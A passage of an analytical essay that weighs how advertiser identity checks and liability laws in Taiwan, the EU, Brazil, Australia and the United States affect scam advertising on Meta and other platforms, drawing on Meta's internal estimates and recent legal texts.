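Both results could be accurate because they cover different things. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over a whole year, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a website for citizens to report fraud, and worked with companies to detect it. Meta's figure is for the verification requirement alone, soon after it began.

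Another of Meta's analyses suggests that verification could not have caused the whole 96% decline. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan were responsible for twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to the total amount, removing every unverified advertiser would have eliminated about two thirds of it. The rest of the decline would then need other causes, unless investment scammers were much less likely than other rule-breakers to get verified.

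The 29% is therefore the better estimate of what identity checks achieve alone, although it is the highest result Meta found and the long-term effect could differ. The effect might grow because banned advertisers can no longer simply return under another invented name, or shrink as scammers find people willing to lend them an identity.

The ministry's figures also depend on how it counted, which Reuters does not explain. If it counted only the ads it could find, search clean-ups like those Meta used in Japan could have lowered the count, although Reuters does not report that Meta used them in Taiwan.

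Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. Before the rule, ads that broke Meta's policies brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of its advertising revenue there. The fines were less than 0.2% of that $342 million. Meta evidently changed its behavior because of the fines it could have faced. The low total might mean that Meta mostly complied, or that regulators caught few of its failures.

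### Where the scams went

Much of the fraud seems to have moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would be too.

Suppose a scammer spends $10,000 on ads, split equally among Taiwan and four other countries. If Meta blocks the ads in Taiwan and the scammer divides that money equally among the other four countries, spending in each rises from $2,000 to $2,500. People in Taiwan no longer see the ads, but Meta still earns $10,000 and the scammer may find just as many victims.

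Even if all $342 million of Taiwan's prohibited advertising had moved abroad, it would have added only about 2% to the $16 billion that Meta expected to earn from such ads worldwide in 2024. An increase that small would be hard for any other government to detect, and Taiwan's 29% reduction therefore cannot be treated as a worldwide one.

The displacement of fraud to other countries gives larger markets a good reason to adopt similar rules and Taiwan little reason to drop its own. Each country that adopts them leaves scammers with fewer places to go. Meta's staff warned in briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg that governments receiving the extra fraud would probably crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

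Scammers can also stay in Taiwan and avoid advertiser checks if they stop buying ads. Mash Yang (2025), on the technology site mashdigi, reports a warning that scam groups there were moving to private messages, where they impersonate people their victims know.

### What worldwide checks would cost Meta

Meta could introduce identity checks in any country in less than six weeks, but it held back because it expected worldwide checks to cost $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. Only 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 came from verified sources, so a loss of 4.8% implies that Meta expected to keep roughly nine tenths of its revenue from unverified sources. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the verified share had since risen to 70%, which leaves fewer advertisers to check.

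The estimated loss is also less than half of the 10.1% of revenue that Meta attributed to scams and other banned ads. Staff may have expected many of the advertisers behind those ads to pass the check, or honest businesses to buy much of the ad space those advertisers gave up.

A firm that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. According to one document, this was too expensive, although Stone said Meta turned the firm down because its process took too long. Managers also worried that if every advertiser had to pass a check, fewer might pay for "Verified for Business", a badge with customer support that Meta sells for up to $349.99 a month. Like X, Meta was selling a form of verification, which gave it a reason not to check every advertiser.

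Meta nearly adopted verification requirements voluntarily. According to a strategy document from November 2024, acting first would let the company spread the change over time and "set our own definitions of verification". Staff planned to announce the decision in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement to the second half, and then cancelled it. The documents do not explain why Meta's leaders changed their minds.

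Instead, Meta followed what staff called a "general global playbook". A year before it expected a new rule, it would offer regulators a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it would check only "new and risky" advertisers. If a government still required checks on everyone, Meta would ask for an extension. In Hong Kong, a lobbyist reported that Meta had helped officials write a voluntary charter, with no new commitments, in place of stricter rules. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. The Hong Kong regulators said verification was one of many ways to protect investors, and that those involved in the charter had no power to require it.

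Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had checked more than 90% of them. That makes it hard to argue that such checks are impractical for a large advertising business, though it doesn't show how much fraud they prevented. Meta extended its own checks in India and Thailand during 2025. It reported signs that they were working but gave no figures, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*.

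Meta's staff also estimated that the company might have to pay as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses. If verification reduced those losses by 29%, it would save Meta about $2.7 billion, much less than the $7.9 billion in annual revenue it feared losing. However, this comparison makes verification look worse than it is, because the $7.9 billion is a worldwide maximum and the $9.3 billion covers only Europe and Britain. It still suggests that liability would push Meta towards the measures that prevent the most fraud for the money, which might not be identity checks.

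### Two European laws

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires Meta and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum would have been about $9.9 billion in 2024, roughly what the company thought universal verification might cost in the first year. The Commission fined X a tiny fraction of that amount for its misleading check marks and other violations.

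The duty is also vague. A platform can have many fakes and still comply if its precautions are reasonable, and the Commission has to show that they are unreasonable. By the end of 2025, the Commission had formally asked Meta how the company handled scam ads, and a spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance". PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* (2026) reports that the EU is bringing ChatGPT under its strictest platform rules, so OpenAI may have to consider how fraudsters use it.

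There is little evidence of the Act's effect on fake accounts. The platforms in the NATO centre's tests removed far more fakes in 2025 than in 2024, but the tests do not show whether the law contributed to the increase.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is more specific. Under the agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, a platform may have to reimburse a bank that has refunded a fraud victim. Suppose a fake bank profile on Facebook leads a customer to a false login page, and a thief uses the password to empty the account. The bank normally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from the platform if the platform failed to remove the fake profile quickly once it knew about it, or once it had information from which a diligent company would have recognised it.

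Banks must report such content to platforms without undue delay, and these reports will often establish what a platform knew. For example, a fake profile might cost ten customers €1,000 each before the bank reports it, and ten more the same amount afterwards while the platform does nothing. If the platform had no earlier reason to suspect the profile, it would owe the bank nothing for the first group and about €10,000 for the second. That would far exceed the €50 it might have earned from promoting the profile.

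Most of the frauds described earlier would not lead to such a payment, because the platform owes the bank nothing when this rule does not require the bank to refund the customer. The bank can claim only for transfers the customer did not authorise and for cases in which a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, using channels that appeared to belong to it. According to the Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), payments to a fake relative on WhatsApp or a fake investment adviser do not qualify. Savings sent to an invented girlfriend would not qualify either.

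Legislators had considered making platforms liable more widely, but Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that they kept only the banks' right to compensation. *Shared Liability*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, had criticised an earlier draft by the European Parliament for moving responsibility to companies outside the payment business, arguing that it is banks that oversee and control transactions. That is a fair reason for banks to pay for failures in their own checks. But a bank cannot remove a fake profile or refuse a scam ad, and the platform may have earned money from both.

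The regulation would also affect investment scams. Very large platforms would have to ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation, check it against official registers where automated tools make that practical, and refuse ads from those that provide none. This resembles Taiwan's original rule for financial products. A scammer could still copy a real firm's registration number, or write an ad that does not appear to be for a financial service.

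The regulation is not yet law. The Council approved it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so banks could not use them before about autumn 2028.

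### Brazil's presumption of fault

Until 2025, a platform in Brazil was generally liable for harm from a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Supreme Court overturned much of that rule in June 2025 and settled the wording a year later. Courts now presume that a platform was at fault if unlawful content appeared in a paid ad or boosted post, or spread by artificial means, even if nobody had reported it. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and removed the content within a reasonable time.

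*Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the Brazilian Supreme Court's summary of its 2025 decision, explains that courts may assume platforms knew about unlawful ads because platforms approve the ads they carry. This is nearly the opposite of the position in the United States, where Section 230 ended the FTC's claims about scammers' messages on Match.com. In Brazil, Meta would have to prove that it had been careful. That could be difficult if the ad came from a probable fraudster whom Meta had not banned because the estimated chance of fraud was below 95%, the threshold for a ban that Horwitz and Tham reported.

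The court softened its rule somewhat in June 2026. It replaced a "presumption of liability" with a presumption of fault that the platform can rebut, according to Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026). It also removed a reference to "chatbots or bots" that some might have read as a ban on automation itself, so harmless bots, such as those that post news, should be safe.

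Under a separate rule for fake accounts, a platform that leaves up an account reported as inauthentic can be liable together with the account's owner for the harm the account causes. A victim can then claim the full amount from the platform, which helps when the owner can't be found. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of internet liability law, notes that a platform can avoid this liability for content if a careful review leaves reasonable doubt that the content was unlawful, and that the same rule applies to accounts.

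The presidential decree *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) adds duties that do not depend on a lawsuit. Platforms must try to stop people from buying unlawful ads, and they must keep records of each ad and its advertiser for a year after the ad stops running. Brazil's data protection agency enforces the decree. It took effect on July 20, 2026, too recently for anyone to measure its results convincingly. A rise in removals or lawsuits would not be enough to show that it works, because neither shows whether fewer people are losing money.

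### Australia, the United States and duties to disclose AI

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It is broader than the EU's payment rule because it requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps against scams in general. Victims can seek compensation from a company whose failure contributed to their loss. These duties begin only when the government designates an industry, and the government named banks, telephone companies and digital platforms as the first candidates.

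In the United States, the SAFE TECH Act would have removed Section 230's protection from content that a platform accepted money to carry. Senators introduced it in 2021 and 2023, but neither version became law. This change would help people who sue over scam ads, but it would not have saved the FTC's case against Match.com, because scammers did not pay Match to advertise their messages.

Other laws target people who don't disclose that they are using AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited anyone from using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. A dating company whose software pretended to be a woman to sell credits could break this law. A platform that only hosted somebody else's bot would not, because the law imposes no duty on such platforms.

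Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The duty covers a platform's own AI characters, such as those on Instagram, but it does not make the platform pay for a scammer's unlabelled AI characters. Disclosure laws therefore work best against businesses that regulators can find, and these are also the businesses most likely to have obeyed a simpler rule against deception.

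### Objections and replies

Liability gives platforms a reason to remove lawful material. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 20% chance that a post is unlawful, and it would owe $10,000 if so. Keeping the post has an expected cost of $2,000. If the post brings in only $5, the platform will delete it, even though four out of five such posts are lawful. *STF redefine a responsabilidade das plataformas digitais* explains that Brazil's old rule, which required a court order, was meant to prevent this kind of private censorship.

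Brazil's exception for reasonable doubt reduces the danger. The country's decree also requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and how to contest the decision, and to act against people who abuse the reporting system. But the incentives remain unequal. Justice Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* specifies that, for the most serious categories of illegal content, a platform owes no compensation for removing a post that a court later restores.

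The objection is much weaker for ads. A platform can hold an ad for a day while it checks the advertiser, and the delay seldom matters as much as silencing someone during a political argument. Mistaken bans would still hurt honest businesses, so they need a quick appeal. Rules that apply only to paid content can prevent a good deal of fraud without giving platforms a reason to delete ordinary posts.

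Verification also threatens anonymity, but how much depends on who has to be verified. Taiwan's rule applies to advertisers, so other users can remain anonymous. Some advertisers, such as groups that criticise a violent government, also have good reasons to hide their names. A platform could check their identity without publishing it, but regulators often want some details to be public, and a hacker could steal the records. Brazil's rule on inauthentic accounts may be riskier for ordinary users. If someone reports a critic who writes under a pseudonym, the platform can protect itself most easily by demanding identification or closing the account.

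Verification costs are hardest on small businesses. A $20 fee would have equaled about 5% of the $379 that Cain Maxwell, the seller of firearm mounts who sued Meta, spent on Facebook ads. For DZ Reserve, which spent more than $1 million, it would have been negligible. Meta could absorb the fee. It could also charge only advertisers who spend more than a certain amount, but scammers would then open many small accounts to stay below the limit.

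Small platforms have a similar problem, because a team of fraud reviewers costs a much larger share of their income. The EU requires only very large services to assess risks and check financial advertisers, and Brazil's decree lets regulators set easier requirements for small ones. The EU's rule on compensating banks doesn't exempt small platforms, so a small dating site that ignored a bank's report could owe as much per victim as Facebook. That seems reasonable when the site only has to act on a specific warning. A complete exemption would be risky, because fraudsters can move to small services as easily as to other countries. A company could also split its business among many small sites, as the dating network that Graphika investigated did.
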